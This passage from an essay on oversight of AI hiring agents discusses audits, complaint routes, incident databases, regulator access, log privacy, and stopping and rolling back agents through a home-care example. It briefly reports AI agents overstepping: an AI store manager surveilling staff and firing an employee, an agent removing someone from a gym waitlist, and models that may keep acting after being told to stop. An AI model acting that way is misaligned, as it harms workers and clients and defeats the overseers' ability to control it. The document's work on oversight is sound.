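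Audits also tend to come too late. Suppose the company audits a tenth of its new hires every two weeks. The aide starts work after three days, so there is a 3 in 14 chance that an audit takes place before her first visit, and a 1 in 10 chance that it includes her file. The chance that her file is audited before her first visit is therefore about 2%.

Software can fill most of this gap by comparing the dates of birth in every file each night. The human auditor should spend her time on errors that don't appear in the log. For example, she could order a second background report on 50 recent hires from a different supplier, which might show that the first supplier mixes people up. She could also phone the references that the agent never reached.

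The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues describes an agent that screens and interviews applicants, makes the final hiring decision and then analyzes how its own hires perform. Bias in such a system could last for years, and its worst effects might appear only across many companies. An agency that hires 40 aides a year makes too few decisions to study, but a vendor that serves hundreds of agencies would have enough data. The vendor may prefer not to study it, since any findings could become evidence against the vendor, so an insurer or regulator would have to require the study.

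### Complaints that reach a person

A complaint can reveal problems that logs don't record, such as a client who flinches when the aide comes in. It is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The Next Web reported that the agent sometimes did not reply when the two visitors from Beth Israel Deaconess emailed Andon Market about their purchase.

A human manager may also lack the power to help. The Conversation describes the case of Ibrahim Diallo, who lost his job because a former manager had not renewed his contract in a new computer system. Other automated systems then acted on the lapse, and his managers could neither explain the dismissal nor overrule it. The article attributes the mistake to crude software and argues that real AI might have avoided it. A language model might have detected the anomaly, but Diallo's managers would still have needed a way to override it.

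Wikipedia's experience is more encouraging. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that detects vandalism and sometimes overruled contributors' edits. Contributors objected during its approval process, and its developers refined the rules, limited the bot's authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgments. Unlike people in home care, those contributors could see what the bot had removed, because Wikipedia's edit histories are public.

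In the care case, suppose the client's son notices a bruise and phones the company. If the scheduling agent answers, his complaint goes to the software that sent the aide. The company needs to name in advance an employee who receives every safety complaint and can take an aide off the schedule the same day. The agent may write down what the son says, but it should not close the complaint or decide whether it is serious.

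People can't complain about decisions they don't know about. The Next Web mentions an agent in Australia that removed someone from a gym's waiting list because the booking software allowed it. A rejected applicant or a displaced customer may never suspect that software was involved, which is another reason to require disclosure.

### Incident databases

An incident database collects reports of harm so that other companies can learn from them. The OECD's two entries on Andon Market show how much such a record can differ from what happened. Both use AI-generated text based on news articles and carry a notice that the information does not represent the OECD's official views.

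The April entry gets the main events right, including the surveillance of staff and the attempt to hire a painter in Afghanistan. It describes Luna as running the store "autonomously" but doesn't mention the lab's part in the business.

The entry on the dismissal is less reliable. Its title describes an AI manager firing an employee, "Leading to Financial Losses", which implies that the dismissal caused the losses. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TIME's report, attributes the losses to doubtful business decisions. The OECD's text mentions human involvement only in passing. Andon Labs was more candid in its announcement, which The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes: "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act".

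Neither entry mentions the doubtful applicant whom every model recommended, because the lab's reference rule kept that applicant out and there was no incident to record. Aviation handles near misses better. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of them from pilots and others, and it removes the names before sharing what it learns. A similar system for agents could accept reports from deployers and from the agents themselves, as the 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues suggests.

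Databases that depend on the press would also miss most injuries in home care. If the aide broke the client's wrist, a local newspaper might report it as ordinary abuse and not mention the software that hired her. A count of AI incidents from such a database is therefore better read as a measure of news coverage.

### Regulators, privacy and trade secrets

Regulators can demand records that a company would not publish. The FTC can require documents and testimony during an investigation, and the EEOC can subpoena hiring records after someone files a charge of discrimination. Agencies that license home care companies can usually inspect their files. States can get similar access through lawsuits. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the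 case proceeds, the state can seek internal records that OpenAI's customers have never seen.

These powers work best when the regulator already suspects something. In the care case, a state inspector on a routine visit might open the aide's file, find a clean background check and move on. An inspector who asked for the identifiers the agent had compared would see the problem at once.

A complete log is also dangerous to keep because it would contain the Social Security numbers of 40 applicants, the client's diagnosis and recordings of phone calls. Every employee with access could also read secrets, such as the fall that Zingage's client wanted to hide from her son. Chan and colleagues (2024) note that companies may choose not to store what users send, to protect users' privacy. They also worry that wide access to such records would concentrate power in the companies that hold them.

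Replacing sensitive details with hash codes would not keep them private. A 50-year range contains only about 18,260 dates of birth, so anyone with the hash code for one could quickly hash them all and find the match. The company would do better to encrypt the details, let only a few people unlock them, and record each time someone does. It could delete rejected applicants' files once the legal retention period had passed and keep the aide's file for as long as anyone could sue over her work.

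Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold records. A developer can fairly refuse to publish its model or the details of its security. But the client needs only the instruction, the report and the agent's comparison of the two dates, if it made one, and a court can order the company to show these to her lawyers without making them public. A company that wants more secrecy should have to explain which competitor would benefit from seeing these records. The public has a smaller but legitimate interest in totals, such as how many hires an agent made and how many the company later reversed. Delaware's draft bill would keep most of what its test companies submit to the state from the public.

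### Stopping an agent and reversing its acts

Once the company learns of the mix-up, it has to stop the agent from repeating it. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but no documented way to stop four that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. In home care, switching everything off at 2 a.m. could leave dozens of clients without a morning visit.

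The company should be able to stop the agent from sending job offers while still letting it schedule aides whose records someone has confirmed. It should do this by cancelling the agent's access to the email and hiring tools, because a model may continue after being told to stop. The company also has to stop any other agents that the agent has started. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there was no established method for telling when an agent had created another.

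The company should then search the log for everyone else the agent hired under the same instruction. If the agent compared only names for the aide, it may have done the same for hundreds of other people, some of whom could be in clients' homes that day.

Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes rollbacks, which are tools for undoing an agent's acts, such as changes to pay or internal data. A rollback can restore a database, but other people may have legal rights that it doesn't affect. If the company deletes the $32 offer from its system after the aide has accepted, she still has the email and probably a contract. An agent that mistakenly rejects an applicant can send an apology, but the job may have gone to someone else. Retracting the message about the mother's fall wouldn't help once her son had read it.

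The company can take the aide off tomorrow's schedule in a few seconds, but that doesn't undo the visit she made this morning. Someone has to go to the client's home, check whether the client is hurt, and tell the client's family whose background report the agent relied on.
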